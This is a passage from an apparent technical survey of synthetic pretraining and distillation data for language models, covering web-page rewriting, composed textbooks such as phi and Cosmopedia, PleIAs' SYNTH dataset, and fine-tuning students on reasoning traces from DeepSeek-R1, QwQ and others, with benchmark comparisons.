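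The second comparison is the better guide to what good rewriting adds. DatologyAI chose RedPajama because it has had little curation, but made its own rewrites from a selected, high-quality part of DCLM, so some of the 7.7 comes from starting with better pages. The company separated the effect of rewriting from that of better source pages in a smaller test with billion-parameter students. A mix of good and poor web pages scored 45.6%. Replacing the poor pages with rewrites of them raised the score to 48.6%, and replacing them with rewrites of the good pages raised it to 49.2%. Most of the gain in that test came from rewriting, even though the last student was trained on the same facts twice.

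### How much rewritten text to use

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mostly at Meta, compared rewriting and composing under the same conditions. The researchers trained more than a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The web text was unfiltered Common Crawl, the public archive behind most web collections. Mistral-7B produced three forms of synthetic data: Wikipedia-like rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites, and textbook chapters composed from keywords. One form made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of each model's training data, and the researchers measured the model's loss on 14 kinds of English text from the Pile and on Wikipedia articles.

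Students trained only on rewrites learned no faster than students trained only on web pages. A mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times sooner at the larger data budgets. Training only on textbook chapters was clearly worse than training only on web pages, and a mixture with one-third textbook chapters overtook web pages alone only after about 20 billion tokens. In a finer search, the best share of rewrites settled at around 30%, while the best share of textbook chapters was often below 5% for small models and data budgets.

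These speed-ups differ mainly because the baselines do.

| Rewritten data | Compared with | Measure | Student reaches the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP (Maini and colleagues) | C4 | Question answering | About 3 times sooner |
| BeyondWeb (DatologyAI) | RedPajama | 14 tests | 7.7 times sooner |
| BeyondWeb (DatologyAI) | Nvidia's best rewrites | 14 tests | 2.7 times sooner |
| One-third rewrites (Kang and colleagues) | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Loss on varied text | 5 to 10 times sooner |

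A developer who already filters web pages carefully should expect smaller gains from rewriting than the larger figures. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published rewriting prompts on students with 1.2 billion parameters. Each student trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewrites and half good web pages from FineWeb. Seven of the prompts beat the FineWeb pages alone, which averaged 11.82 out of 100 on 12 tests. But DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages with no rewriting, scored 13.77, and only Nvidia's question-and-answer prompt clearly beat that, at 14.58.

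Four new prompts did better than DCLM. They turned each page into a mathematical word problem (15.31), a table with a question about it (14.83), a list of frequently asked questions (14.45) or a tutorial (14.30). With a different rephraser, the table format reached 17.18. The improvement varies by test. In one comparison, tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by almost 19 points over DCLM but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that merely resembles the tests. Part of the rise in such averages probably comes from practice at answering questions about a passage.

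The same problem may explain why researchers disagree about the best mixture. Maini's team used half rewrites, Kang's found about 30% best, and scores in Niklaus's experiments peaked at 60% to 80%. Kang's team measured loss on text that people wrote, which rises when a student sees too little human writing, while Niklaus's team measured scores on questions. All three teams found some benefit in keeping original pages, though for a few formats it was tiny. For example, word problems alone scored 15.20, and mixing them with original pages scored 15.31.

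It is also unclear whether the benefit persists in much larger students. Kang and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that it shrinks as the student grows and its data stays fixed, and that larger students tolerate a smaller synthetic share. DatologyAI saw no such decline, with leads over RedPajama of 6.7, 7.3 and 7.1 points at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. However, the smallest student trained on more than five times as many tokens as each of the other two, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size.

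### A small rephraser is enough

A large rephraser would cancel much of the saving, since the compute needed to write each token grows with the model's size. Every team that varied the size found that the benefit levels off early. With rephrasers of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, DatologyAI's students scored 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%, against 45.5% without rewriting. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama was better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion gave no further gain, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were worse. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests of Google's Gemma models, the benefit levelled off at 1 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter version scored half a point lower than the 1-billion one, a difference close to the variation between repeated runs. Increasing the size to 4 billion parameters did help, though, with an elaborate prompt that had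 the rephraser plan before writing.

General ability is also a poor guide to choosing a rephraser. DatologyAI tried four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training data. Niklaus's best rephraser, SmolLM2, completed only 68% of the mathematical solutions it started in a sample of 1,000, while Alibaba's Qwen3 followed the format every time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's output did better. In a larger sample, more than three-quarters of Qwen3's outputs began with "Problem:", and Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to this repetition. They used SmolLM2 to rewrite FineWeb into FinePhrase, a public collection of 486 billion tokens. The rewriting took about 14,700 GPU-hours, one twenty-fourth of the estimate for an earlier set of 400 billion tokens rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model.

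Specialised training may make a small rephraser even better. For their RePro method, Yu and Xiong rewarded a 1-billion-parameter model for rewrites that were good and faithful to the source. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), which uses RePro as its baseline, reports that RePro outperforms WRAP.

### When the web pages run out

Rewriting can also stretch a limited supply of text. DatologyAI trained student models for 20 billion tokens but gave them only 10 billion tokens of web text. Students that trained on the text twice scored 45.5%. Students that trained on the text and a model's continuations of each passage scored 46.2%, the same as with 20 billion tokens of real text. With BeyondWeb's rewrites, students scored 50.4%. DatologyAI points out that the model that wrote the continuations had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could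 have added some of that knowledge to them. Any model used to rephrase text could add knowledge in the same way.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) proposes a unit for such comparisons called effective tokens, the amount of fresh human text that would give the same performance if the student trained on it once. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each page many times as a Wikipedia article. The rewrites condense the pages, averaging 708 tokens compared with 1,243 for web pages in the collection, partly because the output is capped at 1,024 tokens.

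Large developers have widely adopted rewriting. DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using it substantially or benefiting from it. *It's All Training* (2026) adds MiniMax's models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Arcee's Trinity Large (2026). According to Niklaus and colleagues, Trinity Large is one of several recent models that were each pretrained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

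### Composed textbooks: phi and Cosmopedia

Developers trained models on composed text before they tried rewritten text. In 2023 Microsoft trained phi-1, a small programming model, partly on textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. Its successor, phi-1.5, had 1.3 billion parameters, trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, and matched the scores of much larger models. Microsoft did not release the data, and Maini and colleagues noted that outsiders could not tell whether the models scored well because the text was better or because its topics suited the tests.

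Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, then publicly reproduced the method. Its dataset, Cosmopedia, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories composed by Mixtral 8×7B, an open model, with prompts derived from web pages on a set list of topics. DatologyAI later had an 8-billion-parameter model summarise web pages with a two-line prompt. Models trained on the summaries scored 46.7%, against 47.1% with Cosmopedia and 45.5% with no synthetic data, so summarising existing pages gave most of the improvement that Cosmopedia did. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, Cosmopedia scored 10.33, below both DCLM and the good FineWeb pages.

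Later phi models brought curated web text back, partly to add variety and partly to improve factual grounding. *It's All Training* argues that writing everything from a single textbook template left phi-1.5 and Cosmopedia with too little variety. Kang and colleagues, summarising Microsoft's own account, say that heavily synthetic training helps a model reason but weakens its factual grounding and makes it more prone to hallucinate.

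By phi-4, the pretraining data combined composed and rewritten text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data was 40% synthetic, 15% rewritten web pages and 15% web pages, with the rest mainly code and acquired material such as books. The team made about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text in 50 varieties. Since synthetic text made up 40% of a run of about 10 trillion tokens, the model must have trained on it about ten times over.

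Most of these varieties started from human writing. For one, Abdin and colleagues collected questions from websites and had a model answer each several times. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if no two did. For another, they took existing code, had a model write an instruction that would call for it, and kept the pair if a model could regenerate nearly the same code from the instruction. They found questions written by people much more useful than synthetic ones, and found that small errors in a seed text badly damaged the text made from it.

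The finished phi-4 scored 80.4% on competition mathematics and 56.1% on graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o, its teacher, scored 74.6% and 50.6%. Training after pretraining contributed to phi-4's scores on these reasoning tests. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3.0% and GPT-4o 39.4%. Size explains some of that gap, since an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters scored 5.4%. Still, the results fit the pattern of strong reasoning and few facts that Microsoft described.

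### SYNTH: composing from Wikipedia passages

The most ambitious current attempt at composing is SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens from the French company PleIAs. PleIAs intends it to replace pretraining, instruction training and reasoning training with a single stage. To avoid the weaknesses of the textbook approach, PleIAs tries giving the teacher a passage to work from and varying the task as well as the topic. SYNTH falls somewhere between composing and rewriting, because the teacher writes new questions and reasoning but is supposed to take the facts from the passage.

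The seeds are 58,698 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* explains that 50,000 of them come from Wikipedia editors' list of the most important subjects, and most of the others cover law, medicine and chemistry. PleIAs used every section of the 10,000 most important articles, but only the opening summary of the other 40,000 on the list. It also added several thousand pages from Wikibooks, mostly about cooking, and 130 documents on recent events, AI research and the models themselves.

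Two auxiliary models then write most of the text, one producing questions and the other answers. PleIAs fine-tuned these smaller models on example questions and answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model. The question writer is a version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. Gemini wrote about 133 million tokens, and the smaller models wrote about 600 times as much.

PleIAs had found that a single large model kept repeating the same phrasings even when its instructions varied. The pipeline therefore draws random constraints for every question. They fix the type of question (six options, such as comparison or prediction), its difficulty, the kind of reader asking, the expected result, the language and, in a later part of the data, the style. Leaving out language and style, there are 6 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 216 combinations. The pipeline processes every seed passage 100 times.

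The expected result is the only constraint with deliberately uneven odds. The passage answers the question in 80% of cases, the answer is negative in 10%, the question is absurd in 5%, and the question is ambiguous in 5%. In an invented example, the seed is a passage about Dodoma, which lies far inland, and the draw is "simple, informal reader, absurd". The question writer might ask which ocean the city's harbour opens onto, and a good answer would correct the premise. Without such examples, every question in the corpus would have a confident answer, and the student would learn to always give one.

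The answer writer receives the question, the seed passage and, to encourage connections between subjects, the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection. It writes a reasoning trace before the answer, using a shorthand with special symbols for inferences, checks and levels of confidence, so that a small student model can fit more steps into a short text. Other parts of the pipeline produce arithmetic problems with randomised numbers, multiple-choice questions, translations, corrections, creative writing, and answers that cite up to ten retrieved passages. About a fifth of SYNTH is in languages other than English.

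### How SYNTH's students compare

In the main experiment, PleIAs pretrained three models that differed only in their data. Each has about 600 million parameters and was trained for the same number of steps, covering about 158 billion tokens. One was trained on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia, and one on FinePDFs-Edu, a collection of educational PDF documents. After pretraining, the Wikipedia and FinePDFs-Edu models gave no valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so PleIAs fine-tuned them on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions. The SYNTH model had no further training.

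| Pretraining data | Passes over the data | Fine-tuned afterwards | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | About 2 | No | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| English Wikipedia | About 17 | Yes | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | About 1.2 | Yes | 25.1% | 13.5% |

SYNTH leads by 16 to 17 points on multiple choice and 11 to 14 on open-ended questions. Training the students took about the same compute in all three runs, but that excludes the compute used to generate SYNTH. If a quarter of the generation compute is assigned to each of the four models trained on SYNTH in the paper, the SYNTH model took more than twice the GPU-hours of either of the other two, even without counting the calls to Gemini.

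Random guessing among four options scores 25%, so the multiple-choice tests detected almost nothing that the two rival models had learned. The comparison therefore shows that SYNTH teaches a very small model to answer questions and that raw text plus brief fine-tuning does not. It is much weaker evidence about how much the three models know. The rivals were also handicapped by their training text. Wikipedia was repeated for 17 passes, far beyond the point where repetition stops helping, and both rival collections are in English, although the multilingual tests counted every available language. Neither is a strong general web collection like DCLM.

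An outside comparison that did include DCLM found the opposite. Niklaus and colleagues pretrained students on an earlier release of SYNTH, and those students averaged 10.03, below the 13.77 for DCLM and slightly below Cosmopedia. The students were larger but trained on only 21 billion tokens. The tests also differed. Niklaus and colleagues compared the probabilities a student gave each possible answer after three worked examples, whereas PleIAs asked questions in a chat format and let the model write a reasoning trace first, as it had in training. Because each test suits a different kind of data, neither result refutes the other.

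The SYNTH models trail a published model, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, by 4.7 points on multiple-choice questions and 0.7 points on open-ended ones. Alibaba trained that model on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as many as were used for the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model. The models differ in design and later training as well as data, so *It's All Training* offers the comparison only as context.

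The reasoning traces account for little of the lead. PleIAs retrained the 600-million-parameter model on the same questions and answers without the traces, keeping the number of tokens, steps and distinct examples the same. Multiple-choice accuracy barely moved, from 42.2% to 41.8%, and open-ended accuracy fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. The losses were concentrated in two tests, TruthfulQA (down 9.1 points) and questions about nuclear engineering (down 10.0). Recall of facts stayed about the same, and accuracy rose by 3.9 points on a test in which the supplied text conflicts with what the model has learned. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

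SYNTH's clearest limitation is the narrow range of its seeds. The models do badly on tests that reward broad web knowledge, such as GeoBench and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. PleIAs measured the effect by asking its largest model about Wikipedia subjects and checking each claim against the article. This model has 13 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active. It declined to answer for 20% of subjects in the seed collection and for 67% of 600 subjects outside it. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims were correct for the seed subjects and 62% for the others. OLMoE, a model with the same active size trained on web text, declined to answer for 7% of the outside subjects and was correct about 81% of the time.

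The high rate of refusal is partly a success, since PleIAs had trained its models to admit ignorance. But a developer who wants the model to know a new subject has to supply passages about it. *It's All Training* describes a case in telecommunications. PleIAs ran technical standards and Wikipedia articles from the field, about 93 million tokens, through the same pipeline and fine-tuned the 600-million-parameter model on the resulting 460 million tokens. The model's score on a test of telecommunications knowledge rose from 41.6% to 56.7%.

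## Copying a stronger model's answers and reasoning

Developers use rewritten and composed text in pretraining. They can also copy a stronger model afterwards, in supervised fine-tuning, by training a base model on the stronger model's answers.

The developer sends prompts to the teacher and saves each prompt with its answer. A program joins the two into one text and marks where the user's part ends and the model's part begins. The student trains on this text by next-token prediction, but the loss usually counts only the tokens of the teacher's answer, so the student learns to answer prompts rather than write them. Training typically runs through the full dataset one to three times.

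Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24. If the teacher answers only "408", the student learns the result but not how to reach it. If the teacher writes "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408", each step is fairly easy to predict from the text before it, and a student that learns to write such steps can use them on other numbers. The developers who first copied chatbots worked mostly from final answers, and for a while their results seemed better than they were.

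### An early objection

After Alpaca, many people in the industry believed that cheap copies nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by building their own copies. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 paid online workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which.

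The workers rated about 70% of the answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, the students did no better than their base models, and training on more conversations didn't help. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, training on the conversations made the students worse.

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
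| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31.

More data did change the student's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model wrote a list 13% of the time. The student did so 50% of the time after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million, about as often as ChatGPT used a list when it answered the same prompts again. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and in nearly all of the students'. When the researchers asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, their best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely inaccurate. A worker who doesn't know the subject can easily miss that, which probably also explains the near-tie between Alpaca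 and its teacher.

Using a larger base model raised both the workers' ratings and the test scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning trains it to draw on what it already knows, so developers of open models should work on better base models. They also repeated other researchers' warning that a student model learns to guess when it is trained on a teacher's answers containing facts it never learned in pretraining.

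The last row of the table fits the paper's title less well. With 6,000 targeted examples, the 13-billion-parameter student closed seven points of the 11-point gap between its base model and ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer in a few words, as the test requires. Still, imitation worked much better when the data focused on the ability being tested.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

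By early 2025, base models had become much stronger, especially at mathematics, and several developers had released models whose long reasoning traces outsiders could read.

Fine-tuning on traces works like fine-tuning on answers, except that the target is the trace, enclosed in markers, followed by the final answer. The loss includes both, so if a trace has 6,000 tokens and the answer has 300, about 95% of the tokens in the loss are reasoning. After training, the student writes its own trace before it answers, so each answer takes far more compute than a chatbot's reply.

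The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well this can work in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, reinforcement learning alone raised the score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

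To make training data for other models, the team used rejection sampling to collect correct solutions from a checkpoint partway through R1's training. They discarded traces that mixed languages or had long paragraphs. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions, translation and other subjects, some reused from an earlier model. Three-quarters of the final set is mathematics and code. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion, close to the figure of around 4 billion in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

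DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on this set for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning. It also fine-tuned its own base model on the set as a step towards the finished R1, making it in effect a seventh student. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Student's starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
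|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 78.1% | 95.4% | 71.2% |
| *R1 checkpoint after its first reinforcement learning stage* | 74.0% | 95.9% | 70.7% |
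| *Finished R1* | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The student trained from the teacher's own base model matched the checkpoint that generated the traces, so the other students' lower scores come mostly from their smaller or weaker starting models. The size of the drop varies a lot by test: the 1.5-billion-parameter student scores 10 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter student on MATH-500, 28 lower on GPQA and 44 lower on AIME.

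The smallest student beat GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%, but on GPQA, where guessing scores 25%, it trailed by 33.8% to 49.9%. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' earlier argument. The student learned how to work through competition problems from the traces, but most of the science had to come from its own pretraining. The kind of pretraining matters as well as the amount, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did better on AIME than an 8-billion-parameter general model trained on the same traces.

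### Imitation or reinforcement learning for a small model

DeepSeek also tried to get the same result without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts in total. The model reached 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH-500 and 55.0% on GPQA. The student that imitated R1 started from the same base model, had no reinforcement learning, and scored 72.6%, 94.3% and 62.1% on the same tests.

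One reason for the gap is how the algorithm assigns credit. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and the algorithm converts each attempt's reward *r* into an advantage, (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, as they usually do on a problem that the model rarely solves, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. A teacher's trace gives the student thousands of tokens to learn from, even on a problem it would never have solved itself.

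Early in R1's development, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME to two small models, one with 7 billion parameters and the other a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model. It may have worked there because Qwen2-Math-7B had stronger mathematical pretraining.

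The 32-billion-parameter comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. A developer could also use both methods. DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning to the distilled students would raise their scores substantially, but skipped it to isolate the effect of imitation. It considered imitation economical, but thought that going beyond existing abilities might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

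### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a much smaller training set that would still work. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly competition mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They then selected 1,000 of these across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

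The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA. The AIME score rose further, to 56.7%, when a program kept the model from ending its trace too early at test time. The program blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait", which made the model continue and sometimes correct itself.

An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the thousand answers correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. For a follow-up, s1.1, they replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026), and 63.0% of those answers were correct.

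The choice of questions mattered a lot. A thousand questions picked at random gave 36.7% on AIME 2024, and a thousand picked only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than before fine-tuning. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which on a 30-problem test is one problem more than the chosen thousand gave. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −13 to +20 points. A good thousand examples can evidently produce a large gain, but the interval is too wide to rule out a real benefit from more data.

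Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples suffice because the model had already seen a lot of reasoning in pretraining, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, more firmly describes reasoning as "latent in pretrained weights". The scores don't directly establish either claim, and the OpenThoughts project, which trained smaller students on far more data, gives some reason for doubt.

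### OpenThoughts: which examples make the best student

Most developers of reasoning data had relied on rules of thumb. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) instead ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments. For each, they made a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They varied one step of making the data at a time and carried the best practical option into the next step. The table gives some of the results, and each row uses questions only from the field it names.

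| Step | Options | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of question sources mixed (code) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 39.9, 41.3, 38.6, 37.0, 36.4 |
| Answers per question (science, exact duplicates removed) | 1, 4, 16 | 35.0, 35.8, 36.2 |
| Answers kept (mathematics) | Random half, those a GPT model approved | 41.6, 40.0 |
| Teacher (mathematics) | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 44.2, 41.6, 30.6 |

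The source of the questions made the largest difference. Guha and colleagues tried 27 sources for code, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer the questions from each. Scores differed by 17.2 points between the best and worst code sources. It mattered little whether people or models had written the questions. Models trained on the best synthetic and best human-written mathematics sources scored 58.8 and 58.5 on the mathematics tests.

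The score was highest with one or two good sources and lower with many. Each added source ranked lower than those already in the mix, so the drop could be due to lower quality rather than greater variety.

The team then selected the hardest questions from the best sources. For code, a small OpenAI model rated each question's difficulty. For mathematics and science, a model answered each question and the team kept the questions with the longest answers. Compared with random selection, this improved the average score by 4% in mathematics and 6% in code. It also worked better than the text classifiers that developers use to filter web pages for pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues had also favoured hard questions with long traces.

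Training on 16 teacher answers per question worked about as well as training on one answer each to 16 times as many questions. In a set of 31,600 examples, this means fewer than 2,000 distinct questions were about as useful as 31,600. Good questions are scarce and a teacher can always write another answer, so Guha and colleagues used 16 answers per question in the final set.

They didn't filter those answers. To test filters, they generated twice as many answers as they needed, applied each filter and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. In mathematics, no filter beat a random selection. In code and science, the best filters did no better than training on all the answers, though using all of them gave the student twice the data. This may be because checks pass easy problems more often than hard ones, so a filter removes some of the most useful examples. A wrong answer can also follow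 thousands of tokens of mostly sound reasoning. DeepSeek had kept only correct solutions, but it didn't publish a comparison with unfiltered ones.

### When the stronger model is the worse teacher

Up to this point the project had used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, as was standard. Guha and colleagues then compared it with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba. R1 is stronger on several tests, leading by 9 points on CodeElo (competitive programming), 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet QwQ's students scored higher on average, by 1.9 points when trained on code questions and 2.6 when trained on mathematics questions. The students trained on mathematics questions scored 71.6 on the mathematics tests with QwQ as the teacher, compared with 64.8 with R1.

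In the earlier experiments with Google's Gemma models, a weaker teacher was better only because it could write more answers for the same compute, but here both teachers wrote the same number. QwQ's text may be easier for the student model to predict because Alibaba developed both models. All these ablations used one student model, so they can't separate that explanation from other causes. The result also has exceptions. With mathematics questions, R1's student did better on the code tests, by 14.9 to 10.9.

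The third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did far worse. A student trained on its answers to code questions scored 0.5 on the code tests, which is so low that the format of the answers may explain it. All three teachers used the same sampling settings, which might not have suited them equally.

The full recipe produced 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The student trained on them, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% on 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. Two models made by training DeepSeek's student further with reinforcement learning averaged 52.9% and 51.6%.

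Some of that lead depends on who runs the tests. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, tested both students again.

| Tested by | OpenThinker3-7B, AIME 2024 | DeepSeek's 7B student, AIME 2024 | OpenThinker3-7B, GPQA | DeepSeek's 7B student, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | – | 55.5% | – | 49.1% |
| Guha and colleagues | 69.0% | 51.3% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Ettinger and colleagues | 67.7% | 54.9% | 47.6% | 54.4% |

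The OpenThoughts model leads the DeepSeek student on AIME whichever group's scores are used. On GPQA, the groups' scores for the same DeepSeek student range from 33.2% to 54.4%, enough to change which model is ahead. The groups used different test settings and perhaps different subsets of the questions. OpenThoughts is therefore good evidence about how to teach mathematics, but its large reported gain in science may come mostly from a low score for the DeepSeek student.

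### Teaching a skill or eliciting one

If fine-tuning only elicits a skill the base model already has, a few examples should give most of the gain, and mistakes in them should do little harm. If fine-tuning teaches the skill, scores should keep rising with more examples.

The s1 results are consistent with elicitation, because a 32-billion-parameter model gained 23 points on AIME from a thousand examples, almost half of which had wrong answers. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning results are also consistent with it, because R1-Zero developed long reasoning without being fine-tuned on a teacher's traces. However, DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI models, since the web pages used for pretraining contained many of their answers. The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B partly addresses this concern. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before OpenAI's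 o1 introduced reasoning models of this kind, and it still improved with reinforcement learning.

Smaller students seem to learn more from their teachers' examples. The successive 7-billion-parameter models in the OpenThoughts project scored 14.3% on AIME 2024 with 17,000 examples, 29.3% with 114,000, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The recipe also improved between versions, but when Guha and colleagues kept the recipe fixed and increased the data from 316 to 31,600 examples, scores rose throughout that range. Even at 32 billion parameters, the student with more data did better. DeepSeek's student trained on 800 times as many examples as s1 and scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for s1, although the two had different teachers.

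Both processes probably occur, in proportions that depend on the base model. A large model with plenty of mathematics in its pretraining data needs only a demonstration to start working through problems at length, and further examples make it more reliable, while a small model has more to learn. One could test this directly by sampling the base model hundreds of times on each problem and checking whether the fine-tuned student solves any that the base model never does. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a related test by taking a majority vote over 64 answers from the model they had started from. The majority answers still scored below s1, but a majority vote misses problems that a model solves only occasionally.

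### Olmo 3: imitation as the first of three stages

Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that released the data and code for every stage of the model's training. Imitation begins before fine-tuning, because the team deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in a 100-billion-token mix used in the last stages of base-model training.

Fine-tuning then uses about 2.3 million examples, including roughly 750,000 mathematics problems from OpenThoughts with reasoning traces by QwQ-32B. Where the original traces had been cut off at 16,000 tokens, the team had QwQ generate complete ones with a limit of 32,000. QwQ also answered the programming questions, up to 16 times each, and the team kept the answers that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chat and safety answers. The team removed answers that named other developers' models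 and traces that reflected Chinese political values, because the student model could learn to reproduce both.

After this, further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, made Olmo 3 worse. The team instead used the same traces for direct preference optimisation. For each of 200,000 prompts, they paired an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model, and trained Olmo 3 to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 learned from the difference between the two answers, so the better one could help even though imitating it did not. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

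| After | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 73.5% | 95.6% | 55.7% | 37.0% |
| Preference pairs | 76.0% | 95.9% | 57.6% | 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 76.8% | 96.1% | 58.1% | 47.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 80.6% | 96.2% | 56.7% | 68.1% |

Olmo 3 had most of its final ability in mathematics by the end of the imitation stage. Reinforcement learning contributed much more to following instructions, where a program can check whether an answer meets the stated conditions. Olmo 3's score on GPQA hardly changed at any stage after imitation. Qwen3 32B scored 67.3% on it. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model had a similar deficit in knowledge, which Ettinger and colleagues attribute mainly to Alibaba training its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from its largest one.

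### Imitation in 2026

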